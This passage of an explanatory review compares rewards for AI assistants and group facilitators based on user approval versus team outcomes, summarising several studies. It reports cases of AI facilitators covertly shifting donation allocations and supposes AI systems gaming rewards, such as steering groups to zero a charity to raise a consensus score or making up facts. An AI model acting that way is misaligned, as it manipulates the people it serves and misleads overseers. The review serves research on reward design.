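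COSHOP shows why a reward should depend on what the user manages to do with the agent's work. Rewarding the agent for having the right item on its list would give it no credit for a report that helps the user choose. Rewarding it for team accuracy would give it that credit, though nobody has yet trained an agent this way and tested the result with people.

### What it would take to count colleagues

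A user who asks for a report may know little about what their colleagues need from it. Neither RLHS nor CollabLLM would necessarily correct this. CollabLLM's simulated conversation ends when the user is satisfied, before the colleagues open the report, so simulating ten turns ahead instead of two would still leave out their reactions.

RLHS could take colleagues into account more easily. Before asking for a rating, the developer could tell the user that two colleagues had each lost 25 minutes to gaps in the report. A considerate user would then give the assistant a lower rating. But the rating would reflect the colleagues' lost time only as far as the user cared about it, and a user who had saved half an hour might still be pleased. In the paper's mathematics, the "human" can be a group or an institution, but only one with a single set of preferences. The experiments involve only individual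 customers.

To count colleagues in their own right, a developer would have to continue the simulation past the handover and add their results to the reward:

```
reward = average over simulated futures of
         (user's result + w₁ × colleague 1's result + w₂ × colleague 2's result)
```

The simulation would need to include what each colleague knows, what they must do with the report, and what happens when something is missing. Someone would also have to choose the weights w₁ and w₂. Two projects, OMAR and Ampersand, do train models in simulations with several people.

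Realistic colleagues would be harder to simulate than realistic users. Suh and colleagues learned how users write from a large public collection of AI chats, but no such collection shows how people puzzle over a report, ask its author for a missing figure or quietly fix the problem themselves. Code reviews on GitHub come close, but only for software. Without such data, a language model playing a colleague might well be as patient and cooperative as one playing a user. If so, it would accept the polished draft with the gaps, and training would produce more drafts like it.

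The hidden-details experiment suggests a way to rely less on simulated opinions. A developer could take real projects, list the facts each colleague needed for the next step, and hide some of them from the assistant. The assistant would have to ask the user for the hidden facts. Its reward would be the share of them that reached the right colleague, minus a penalty for time spent reading, and would not depend on anyone's satisfaction. If the user didn't know a fact, the assistant should get credit for marking it as missing, because otherwise it would have a reason to make one up.

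## AI facilitators in group decisions: ratings and results compared

RLHS and CollabLLM train assistants that talk to one user. An AI can also facilitate a group's discussion, for example by summarising the conversation or inviting quiet members to speak, while leaving the decision to the group. (The Habermas Machine goes further and drafts statements for a group to agree on.) The people who rate a facilitator are the people it is meant to help, so this is the setting where approval seems most likely to track team outcomes.

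Several recent experiments measured both what group members thought of an AI and what their group achieved. None trained an AI on either measure. In most, three to five strangers recruited online discussed a researcher-designed task by text for five to ten minutes. Colleagues who share a history or have a stake in the decision may respond differently.

### Dividing money between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, let 846 people help decide how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members of three-person groups privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, then privately split it again. The closer a group's final splits were to one another, the more they counted towards the donations, so members had a reason to seek agreement.

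The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much members disagree about each charity with how much they would disagree by chance:

```
alpha = 1 − (disagreement about each charity / disagreement expected by chance)

consensus score = (300 × alpha + 100) / 4, kept between 0 and 100
```

Full agreement scores 100 and chance-level agreement scores 25. The same differences between members produce a higher score when the charities get very unequal shares, because chance disagreement is then much larger. For example, three members who choose splits of 40/30/30, 30/40/30 and 35/35/30 score about 33, while three who choose 70/30/0, 60/40/0 and 65/35/0 differ by exactly the same amounts but score about 98. An AI trained on this score could therefore raise it by steering groups towards giving one charity nothing.

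The larger of the two experiments, with 225 groups, compared having no facilitator with using two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised, and the other had a list of common problems, such as agreeing too soon, with a response to each. Every group tried all three conditions.

| Average per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before the chat | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
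| Consensus after the chat | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much consensus rose. Simpler measures, such as the distance between members' splits, also showed only small differences, so the quirk in the score doesn't explain the result. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the unaided discussions ended in full agreement.

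Participants still preferred having a facilitator when they compared the three rounds at the end, but the ratings they gave after each round showed no such preference. Whether they favoured the facilitator therefore depended on how the researchers asked. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, the kind of question that favoured the facilitator here. Parisi and colleagues suggest that part of the preference may be due to novelty.

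The smaller experiment compared three models as facilitators. People preferred Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Those two wrote 539 and 579 words per chat, against Haiku's 226, while the three people together wrote only 100 to 122. Consensus rose by 28 points with Haiku, 26 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5 mini. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the wordier models helped groups more, even though a reward based on user approval would have favoured them.

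### Shifts in the money that nobody in the group could see

The facilitators did affect where the money went. Groups with the problem-spotting facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than unaided groups did, and groups with the summarising one gave it 3.8 points less. The average charity received a third of the budget in its round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, so a fluke is unlikely even after allowing for the 18 comparisons.

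The transcripts suggest that facilitators shifted allocations by repeating members' proposals, which gave unusual proposals more weight. In one chat from the smaller experiment, a member suggested 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for an orphans' charity. Another had split everything evenly between the animal charities but was willing to change. The facilitator kept bringing up the 50/50/0 split and asking each member to confirm it until all three had accepted, though it also asked whether anyone wanted to give the orphans a small share.

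There is no correct amount to give the Global Fund for Women, so a shift in the amount doesn't necessarily make the decision worse. The shift is still concerning because the facilitator was supposed to be neutral and members could not have noticed the effect, which is visible only in a comparison of many groups with and without a facilitator.

The chat records also don't clearly support members' sense of inclusion. In almost 200 comments, members said they preferred one of the facilitators because it included everyone. Yet messages were no more evenly spread among members than in unaided chats, and each group wrote about one message fewer. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, since message counts are a crude measure of inclusion. Someone who writes a single message could still influence the group if the facilitator repeats it to the others. But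 the "felt heard" ratings didn't rise either, so there is little evidence that facilitators made groups more inclusive.

### A hiring decision with scattered information

A group's result is easier to judge when the decision has a right answer. Psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1980s with the hidden-profile task, in which each member holds part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

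In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a task of this kind to 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten qualities, and the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most qualities. All members saw the ratings for four qualities, and each member also saw the ratings for two that the others could not see.

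| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| The group, if it pools everything | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest, each member had a private one. The facilitators ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. When new messages arrived, the model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to someone quiet, and an argument against the choice the group was leaning towards. It wrote the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70.

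The facilitators learned the candidates' ratings only if members mentioned them. But the researchers told the shared facilitator which member knew about which qualities, and told both kinds of facilitator to list each candidate's exceptional ratings in their summaries. A facilitator in a real meeting would rarely know so much about who knows what or how to score the options.

Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A. The second row below is calculated from the odds ratios they report for unanimous votes, and the third row from the first two.

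| Result | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose A unanimously | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Groups that chose anyone unanimously | 23 of 46 | 37 of 46 | 38 of 46 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |
| Privately held facts about A that members shared | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Either kind of facilitator raised the rate of correct decisions by 24 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Most of the gain seems to have come from turning split votes into agreement. Groups that agreed were right about two thirds of the time in every condition, and the number of unanimous wrong choices also rose, from 8 to 11 or 12. More agreement still helps a committee that has to hire somebody, because agreement on a random candidate would be right only a third of the time. But a reward for agreement alone would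 also have credited the facilitators for the wrong choices.

### What the members of hiring groups noticed

Members rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference, about half a point out of five, was on whether the facilitator had felt like a collaborator. Some people with a private facilitator disliked that everyone received different messages. Training on approval would therefore have favoured the shared version, with no apparent harm to the group. With 46 groups in each condition, though, a moderate difference in accuracy could have gone undetected.

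All participants, including those without a facilitator, also rated how well their group had pooled information and weighed the options. These ratings did not differ between conditions, even though facilitated groups were far more likely to choose correctly. Members filled in the survey right after voting, apparently without first learning the right answer, so they probably couldn't take the result into account, like the shoppers in the RLHS study.

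### More facts, but no better decisions

An earlier experiment found no such gain in accuracy. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026, first released in August 2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw about half of the 30 facts about the cities. The full set of facts favoured Eldoron, but the facts each member saw favoured Myloria.

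Each group had either no facilitator, a one-off reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o, which posted a message about every 90 seconds. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of unaided ones. Yet 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

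Groups had trouble using the facts as well as sharing them. In 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, a simple count of the positive and negative facts that members had mentioned would have favoured Eldoron, but most of those groups chose something else. If a developer had rewarded the facilitator for the number of facts shared, it would have scored well even though it did not improve decisions on average.

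The two hidden-profile experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. All five members of each city group started out favouring the same wrong city, whereas one member of each hiring group started out favouring the right candidate. The hiring groups also had an explicit rule for scoring candidates, while the city groups had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. In the city experiment, 254 of the 281 groups were unanimous, so a facilitator had few split groups to bring together. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 facilitator could argue against the group's favourite. We can't tell from these experiments which difference mattered most.

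Members' ratings were fairly accurate on the points they could observe. On a five-point scale, they rated GPT-4o 0.4 points higher than the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and 0.6 points higher for summarising it. Groups with GPT-4o did share about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human facilitator. Members also found GPT-4o more distracting, understandably, since its messages averaged 79 words and the human facilitators' averaged nine. Ratings of the group and the task were similar in all conditions, and so was the quality of the decisions.

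People can also fail to notice when a discussion is better. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants thought through a political question with a chatbot for seven minutes, then discussed it in a three-person group chat without AI. About 62% of these groups had better discussions than the typical group whose members had watched an unrelated video, based on how well people justified their views and responded to others. But participants in all conditions gave similar answers to most survey questions after the discussion. The same AI model ran the reflection and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards a style of argument encouraged during the reflection, although checks against human raters and another model supported them.

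### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

A single short chat can't show whether people's opinions of an AI change as they get used to it. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 teams of university students who worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. Nine teams had a challenging version, which questioned quick agreement and raised other perspectives. Eight had a supportive version, which invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions but offered no solutions.

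Students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session the researchers analysed. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Students also rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive version started with lower ratings than the others but finished with higher ones. A developer who looked only at helpfulness ratings would have dropped the supportive version in the first week.

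Dropping the AI may not have been a mistake. The study had no teams without an AI, and both of its measures were opinions, since it did not assess the quality of anyone's work. The teams that found the AI least helpful reported the most improvement in their collaboration (a correlation of 0.64). Nixon and colleagues point out that students may have bonded over putting up with it. If so, the AI deserves little credit for the teams' growing satisfaction, and rewarding it for that would be a credit assignment error.

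People don't always prefer to be challenged, either. In Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, 905 people worked in groups of three without being told that some of their teammates might be AI. Contrarian AI teammates made people feel less safe about speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion, while supportive ones improved it. The students, by contrast, knew that their teammate was an AI, and its challenging version mostly asked tentative questions. People may tolerate challenge more readily in that form, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

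### When ratings and results agreed

The comparisons with a measured group result fall into a pattern.

| Comparison | Members' ratings | Group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Charities: facilitator or none | Preferred a facilitator at the end, but rated the rounds alike | Consensus no higher, some allocations shifted |
| Charities: wordier or briefer model | Preferred the wordier models | No clear difference in consensus |
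| Hiring: facilitator or none | Rated the group's process alike | More correct decisions with a facilitator |
| Hiring: shared or private facilitator | Rated the shared one higher | Equally accurate |
| Host city: GPT-4o or none | Rated the group and task alike | More facts shared, decisions no better |
| Host city: GPT-4o or a human | Rated GPT-4o better at drawing out and summarising facts | More facts shared, decisions no better |

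People did not clearly prefer an AI that made their group's result clearly worse in any of these comparisons. Usually either the ratings or the results changed, but not both. This is less alarming than a direct conflict, but it would still cause problems in training. Training on approval would reinforce behaviour that people prefer even when it doesn't improve the result. Length may be an example, since people in the charity experiment preferred the wordier models, and people in the student teams rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it said more. When the result improves but ratings stay the same, an approval reward would not favour the better facilitator.

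Ratings matched results best when members were asked about something they could see, such as whether the facilitator encouraged people to share. They could not see whether they had picked the right candidate. A developer could therefore ask members about the discussion and get the quality of the decision from another source. GUIDE, a project that trains a facilitator on recorded group discussions, also has to decide what the facilitator should learn from them.

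### Is a fair process worth rewarding in itself?

A defender of approval could object that feeling fairly treated is itself a result, not the poor substitute for one that these comparisons take it to be. People care about having a voice and being treated with respect, and team members who accept how a decision was made may be more willing to carry it out. This objection seems especially persuasive for the charity task, which had no correct split. Agreement there isn't obviously better than an honest difference of opinion, so a process that members liked may have been the most useful thing a facilitator could offer.

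The objection is a good reason to include members' sense of fairness among the team outcomes. Parisi and colleagues also recommend assessing perceptions alongside outcomes and participation. It is a weaker reason to reward that sense alone, because a facilitator can easily produce it. Thanking each person by name and restating what they said may make a group feel included whether or not anyone's view carries more weight. An assistant rewarded only for fairness ratings would quickly learn such habits. None of the experiments checked whether people who had liked the process were more willing to stand by the decision later, which would be the best evidence that the feeling has lasting value.

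The shift away from the Global Fund for Women is a harder problem for this defence. Members could sincerely rate the process as fair while the facilitator moved money in the same direction across dozens of groups. Neither more careful questions nor scoring each group's result separately would reveal the shift, because any single group's allocation looks ordinary. To detect it, a developer would need to run some groups without a facilitator and compare their average decisions with those of the facilitated groups.

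That comparison would work better as a test before release than as a reward. Penalising every shift would be wrong, because a good facilitator should move groups towards candidate A in the hiring task. But when a task has no right answer, a developer should be able to explain any consistent shift before relying on members' ratings to choose between facilitators.

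## A facilitator that learns from recorded group discussions: GUIDE

In the facilitation experiments above, researchers wrote the AI's instructions by hand and didn't use the groups' results to revise them. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had language models write the instructions from records of what real groups said, felt and achieved. Two of the researchers had also worked on the charity experiment. GUIDE learns from team outcomes but doesn't use them as its reward. It chooses which instructions to keep largely by having a model evaluate one turn at a time.

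### Three tasks for 144 teams

Liu and colleagues recruited 432 people online and put them in 144 teams of three. Each team spent five to ten minutes in a text chat on each of three tasks:

- In the open discussion, members debated a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and didn't have to agree. Anyone who sent at least six messages of more than five words earned $2.
- In the charity task, the team had to agree on one of three charities to receive $3. If it couldn't, a random draw decided.
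- In the negotiation, members A, B and C formed a coalition and divided its money in whole dollars. All three could share $10, A and B $9, A and C $7, and B and C $5. Anyone left out got nothing, and nobody earned anything if the coalition's members recorded different splits afterwards.

An AI facilitator running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash joined every chat. The researchers wrote a separate "expert prompt" for each task, drawing on earlier research and pilot studies. After each task, members rated the discussion and the facilitator from 1 to 5 and explained their views in their own words.

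### How GUIDE writes its rulebook

The rulebook starts out empty. GUIDE used conversations from 102 teams to write rules and from 13 others to check them, keeping 29 teams for a final test. It ran for 30 rounds, each with these steps:

1. One model reads ten conversations along with the members' ratings, comments and results, and writes general lessons. If a member complained that the AI cut in too soon, the model looks for the message responsible and suggests a better move.
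2. A second model, the curator, uses the lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules.
3. At moments taken from the checking conversations, the facilitator decides whether to speak and what to say, once with the new rulebook and once with the old one. It has to cite the rules it relied on.
4. A judge model compares the two decisions without knowing which rulebook produced them. It picks one or declares a tie.
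5. Another model reads the judge's reasons and marks each cited rule as helpful, harmful or neutral.
6. A further model looks for mistakes that recur in the judge's verdicts and sends lessons to the curator for the next round.

GUIDE carries the new rulebook forward even if the judge preferred the old one. The judge's verdicts affect the rulebook only through the lessons and through pruning. GUIDE deletes a rule when it has at least five helpful or harmful marks in total, the harmful marks outnumber the helpful ones, and at least 30% of the rule's citations were marked harmful. It also deletes rules that the facilitator hasn't cited for five rounds.

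In early runs, every cited rule got the same verdict as the whole turn, so rules for tense moments were marked down for situations that were already going badly. In one set of 38 citations, 27 counted against the rule under this method, compared with 5 when each rule was marked separately. The separate marks are still only a model's judgment of which rule mattered. Removing a rule and rerunning the same moment would test its effect more directly.

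The final rulebook has 53 rules. For example, the facilitator should wait when a member has just asked another member a question, and it should invite a quiet member to respond to a specific point someone else has made. It must not suggest example figures, which could anchor the group's decision.

### Editing instructions instead of weights

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it produces. GUIDE instead changes the text the model reads before it acts and keeps the weights fixed, an approach it adapts from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) draws an analogy between the two kinds of learning. In ordinary training, an algorithm uses the score to calculate how to adjust each weight, while in this approach a model reads what happened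 and explains in words what to change. The paper calls the analogy "functional, not formal" because the explanation can be vague, mistaken or self-contradictory.

An explanation can also contain far more information than a score. *GEPA* (2025), which describes a related method, argues that written reflection can turn a few attempts into a large improvement, while reinforcement learning often needs thousands. Needing fewer attempts matters when each one takes up three people's time. Developers can also read the rules and delete bad ones, which they can't do with weights.

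But none of this makes up for a poor training signal, and facilitation has no list of correct answers to learn from. On a financial labelling task, Zhang and colleagues found that their method raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with access to the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

### Why the judge scores single moments

Liu and colleagues did not reward the facilitator for each team's result because they had no automatic measure of good facilitation. The open discussion produces no decision, and in the other tasks a facilitator can push a team to agree while some members barely speak.

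Recordings also can't show what a different intervention would have done. Suppose the facilitator spoke in minute two and the new rulebook would have kept it silent. Silence might have changed everything the members wrote afterwards, so the recorded result can't be credited to the new rulebook.

Language models could play the members and continue the conversation from that point, but they may respond differently from people. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) reports a simulation of the host-city experiment. With Claude Sonnet playing the members, the facilitator led groups to share about one more fact, compared with 2.9 more among people. The simulated groups shared about 27 of the 30 facts without help, which left little room for a gain as large as the one among people.

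Running new groups in every round would avoid the problem but would be expensive. Suppose a new rulebook raised the share of teams that agreed on a charity from 85% to 90%. A developer would need about 680 teams for each rulebook to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At the study's base pay of $15 a person, one comparison would cost more than $60,000, and GUIDE ran for 30 rounds.

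The judge therefore chooses the better action based only on the conversation up to that point. Its choice takes the whole group into account, but the reward is still an immediate opinion, as in ordinary RLHF. Real outcomes and members' feelings affect training only through the lessons from the first step.

Those lessons shaped the final rulebook, since 25 of the 53 rules came from them alone, but there is no good evidence that they made it better. In one comparison, leaving them out lowered the rulebook's win rate against the expert prompts from 51.6% to 51.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues ran that comparison before they had improved the judge, and it was biased towards the version without the lessons because the judge used to train that version also graded it.

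### How well the judge stands in for people

To check the judge, 20 people read 50 moments from the recordings and voted on which of two actions was better, with four votes for each moment. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The first version of the judge scored only 0.29. Learning from it produced a rule that the facilitator must speak each time a set number of messages had passed, which none of the 20 people had asked for. This is another example of Goodhart's law, but it was easier to catch because the fault appeared as a written rule.

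Liu and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first classifies the conversation as, for example, productive, confused or stalled, and then scores each action's timing for that state. Kappa rose to 0.70, with 80% agreement. They seem to have refined the instructions on the same 50 moments, so agreement on new moments may be lower. Any two human raters gave the same verdict only 47% of the time, while the judge matched an individual rater's vote 66% of the time.

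These voters also weren't members of the groups. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, argue that a transcript can't show when members would have welcomed a message that nobody sent. They had 89 people chat in small groups and then say when an AI should have posted each of 384 useful messages. The members of a group all chose the same ideal point in the chat for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was a point they all found acceptable.

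The same study gives some support to a judge that favours waiting. When AI models had to decide live when to post, they posted 46% of their messages before any member thought it was time. But these messages all supplied facts, and the best time to draw out a quiet member or settle a dispute may be different.

### Half the wins came from holding back

In the final offline test, the judge compared the learned rulebook's choices with what the expert prompts had done at 736 moments from the 29 unused teams. The rulebook's win rate was 61.4%, counting each tie as half a win. It won outright 274 times, which implies about 356 ties and 106 losses. The same judge had guided the learning, so the result shows that GUIDE learned what the judge rewards, but not that groups would be better off.

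The rulebook's win rate was 66.9% at moments when the expert-prompted facilitator had spoken and 56.0% when it had stayed silent. Rules about restraint account for 134 of the 274 wins, largely at moments when the expert-prompted facilitator spoke and the judge preferred silence. This breakdown, which is Liu and colleagues' own, seems to contradict their reading of the higher win rate as a sign that the rulebook wins with better messages, not just by keeping quiet.

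Some of the rulebook's messages do seem better. It has rules for when someone leaves the chat, which the expert prompts didn't cover. When those rules applied, the judge preferred the rulebook's messages in 63 of the 70 moments that weren't ties.

### The live test with 154 new teams

Liu and colleagues then used the single learned rulebook for all three tasks with 462 new people. Gemini 3 Flash was again the facilitator.

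| Measure | Expert prompts | Learned rulebook | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Felt psychologically safe (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | <0.001 |
| Facilitator made the discussion more productive (1–5) | 3.96 | 3.66 | <0.001 |
| Satisfied with the facilitator (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.03 | <0.001 |
| Agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
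| Agreed on a coalition | 90.3% | 89.6% | 0.85 |
| Coalition's shares added up correctly | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |

The learned facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns and wrote 29% fewer words. Its clearest benefit was the drop in friction. The gain in comfort was tiny and barely statistically significant, and the gain in psychological safety, the study's main measure, narrowly missed significance.

None of the task results changed significantly, but all three in the table got slightly worse, and the study was too small to rule out a real loss. For the charity task, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 3.

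Restraint may have hurt teams in the negotiation. Among teams that agreed on a coalition, the share whose split added up to less than the available money (say, $9 out of $10) rose from 2.3% (3 of 130) to 8.7% (12 of 138). The difference is suggestive (p = 0.023) but not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

One recorded negotiation shows how an expert prompt could prevent this. All three members wanted a three-way split, and the facilitator pointed out that $10 doesn't divide equally into whole dollars. One member then offered to take $2, leaving $4 for each of the others. The learned rulebook also has a rule about checking agreements for errors, but the facilitator rarely acted on it.

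The two groups of teams took part at different times, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a facilitator. The tasks and surveys were identical, but the second group started out less enthusiastic about AI facilitators. On average, they rated the idea that one could make discussions more productive at 3.79 out of 5, compared with 4.00 in the first study.

When Liu and colleagues subtracted each person's expectation from their later facilitator rating, the gap in ratings was no longer significant. But subtraction is only accurate if people who expect one point less also give ratings one point lower, and in a regression the difference was only about 0.44 points. By that estimate, lower expectations explain about 0.1 of the 0.3-point fall in the productivity rating, and the remaining 0.2 is statistically significant (p = 0.003). The fall in satisfaction was no longer significant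 after the same adjustment.

A developer's choice of facilitator would therefore depend on the measure used. Members' ratings of the facilitator favour the expert prompts, and the negotiation results lean the same way, but members' reports of friction favour the learned rulebook. All three measures come from the group, so a developer who used group measures instead of one user's approval would still have to decide what to reward.

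### How silence adds up

Liu and colleagues attribute a weakness of the learned facilitator to its training. The judge assessed each moment separately, so it could reward silence repeatedly without accounting for how a long silence would look to the members. Silence was also a safe option because the expert-prompted facilitator had stayed silent in half of the test moments, and two silent choices automatically counted as a tie.

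In an invented example, staying silent is better than speaking by 0.1 points at each of eight moments. A judge who looks at one moment at a time will choose silence every time, for a total gain of 0.8. But if members conclude after eight silences that the facilitator is useless, and this lowers the score by 1 point, the conversation ends up 0.2 points worse overall.

The live test contains some evidence of this. People who had been willing to have an AI facilitator ended up dissatisfied with it in 42 of 1,302 evaluations in the first study and 75 of 1,389 in the second. In the first study, their dissatisfaction was associated with more turns than usual and more friction. In the second, the facilitator took an average of 3.5 turns when they were dissatisfied and 4.1 when they were satisfied. These are correlations, and some conversations may have gone badly for other reasons, but they fit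 the idea that the facilitator talked too much with the expert prompts and too little with the learned rulebook.

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers report both an agent's win rate and how often it acts. That would expose excessive silence but wouldn't show how much silence is too much. Members' ratings at the end of a conversation contain that information, and Liu and colleagues had collected them for all 432 conversations in the first study. But when building the rulebook, they used the ratings only as material for written lessons, and they didn't give them to the judge that scored each action.

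## Training in simulated groups: OMAR and Ampersand

GUIDE's facilitator seems to have learned to stay silent too often because its training scored one moment at a time. A reward for the team's final result could have reflected the harm from those silences, but that result comes late and has many causes. A project can miss its deadline because a supplier was slow or a manager changed the plan, regardless of what an assistant wrote weeks earlier, and this makes credit assignment hard.

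A standard formula shows how much data this can take. Suppose a developer randomly gives each team one of two versions of an assistant and compares the teams' average results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs:

```
teams per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²
```

Here d is the difference between the versions, in standard deviations of the teams' results. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The last column below gives the cost of paying both groups of three-person teams at GUIDE's base pay of $15 a person.

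| Difference (d) | Teams per version | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | about 120 | about $11,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | $144,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | $3.6 million |

The first row matches the gain that people working alone at Procter & Gamble got from having AI. Two versions of the same assistant probably differ by much less. If five equally useful changes in behaviour make a new version better by 0.1, each change contributes only 0.02, and detecting one of them takes 25 times as many teams as detecting their combined effect.

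Reinforcement learning adjusts the model a little after every batch of episodes. Lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out over many batches, so training can work without proof that each reply helped. But this happens slowly, and training still requires a very large number of episodes when the reward depends mostly on things other than the model's replies.

### Comparing a team with itself

One way to remove much of the noise is a difference reward, an idea from research on teams of software agents:

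```
difference reward = team's result with the assistant's action
                    − team's result had the assistant taken a default action
```

The default might be silence, or whatever an earlier version of the assistant would have written. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the team's result that would have happened anyway. The assistant's choice doesn't affect that term, so any action that raises the difference reward also raises the team's result.

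In the earlier example of the two reports, the shorter draft saved the team five minutes overall. Suppose the team also loses 600 minutes to a late delivery. The team's result is then −595 minutes, and training on that result would discourage a good draft. If the delivery is late in both terms of the formula, the difference reward is still +5.

A real team supplies only the first term, because people who repeat a project will remember their first attempt. A developer can estimate the second term from other teams, which brings back the sample-size problem, or train a model to predict it. Only a simulator can produce it directly, by copying the conversation, replacing one message and running both versions to the end.

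The more closely the results of the two runs are correlated, the fewer runs the developer needs. With a correlation of ρ, detecting a difference of d takes about 16 × (1 − ρ) / d² pairs of runs. At a correlation of 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 160 pairs instead of 1,600 teams per version. At a correlation of zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a conversation can diverge for reasons unrelated to the replaced message. The developer can reduce the influence of this randomness by averaging several continuations of each version, but that takes more computing.

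Difference rewards can also undervalue redundant help. If an assistant warns a team about a deadline twice and either warning would have been enough, removing either one wouldn't change the outcome, so neither earns credit.

Another approach is to trace which actions led to the result. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an online game world in which 3 to 20 AI agents with different roles work together for 50 or more rounds, for example to craft a magic staff. Its measure follows the causal links between the agents' actions and calculates what share of the team's effort contributed to the outcome. This kind of tracing could credit a miner for ore used in the staff even if another miner would otherwise have brought it, whereas a difference reward would not. But tracing is much easier in a game, where software can record every piece of ore, than in a meeting, where a remark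 may change someone's mind without leaving any record.

### OMAR: one model in every role

OMAR trains a language model on the outcomes of whole conversations (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *One Model, All Roles*). A single model plays every participant. On each turn, it writes one message per participant, based on the conversation so far and that participant's role and goals. The program then adds all the messages to the shared history at once. When the conversation ends, each participant receives a reward, and the training algorithm uses everyone's messages to update the model.

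OMAR doesn't replay conversations with a message replaced, so it can't calculate a difference reward. Instead, a second network forecasts the final reward from the conversation so far, which gives the algorithm a rough idea of what to expect anyway. The algorithm then works backwards from the end. In simplified form:

```
last turn:     credit = final reward − this turn's forecast
earlier turns: credit = next turn's forecast − this turn's forecast
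                        + decay × next turn's credit
```

Jiang and colleagues set the decay to 0.9. If a participant's three turns have forecasts of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, and the final reward is 1, the turns receive credits of about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.4. The second turn receives positive credit even though the forecast fell after it, because the conversation ended well.

A further step uses the same kind of calculation to divide each message's credit among its word fragments. The standard algorithm, PPO, would treat the whole conversation as one long message. Jiang and colleagues say this makes the credits vary too much for stable training as conversations get longer.

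### Bargaining with a copy of itself

The first experiment used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play scenes for two characters. Each character has a personality, a secret and a goal, and the two goals usually conflict. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,200 of these scenes, with up to five turns per character.

At the end of each scene, GPT-5 scored both characters on seven criteria, including whether they had achieved their goals, followed social rules and maintained the relationship. Each character's reward was its combined score, which is one AI judge's assessment of how well that character did rather than a team outcome. The other character's interests count only where they affect criteria such as the relationship.

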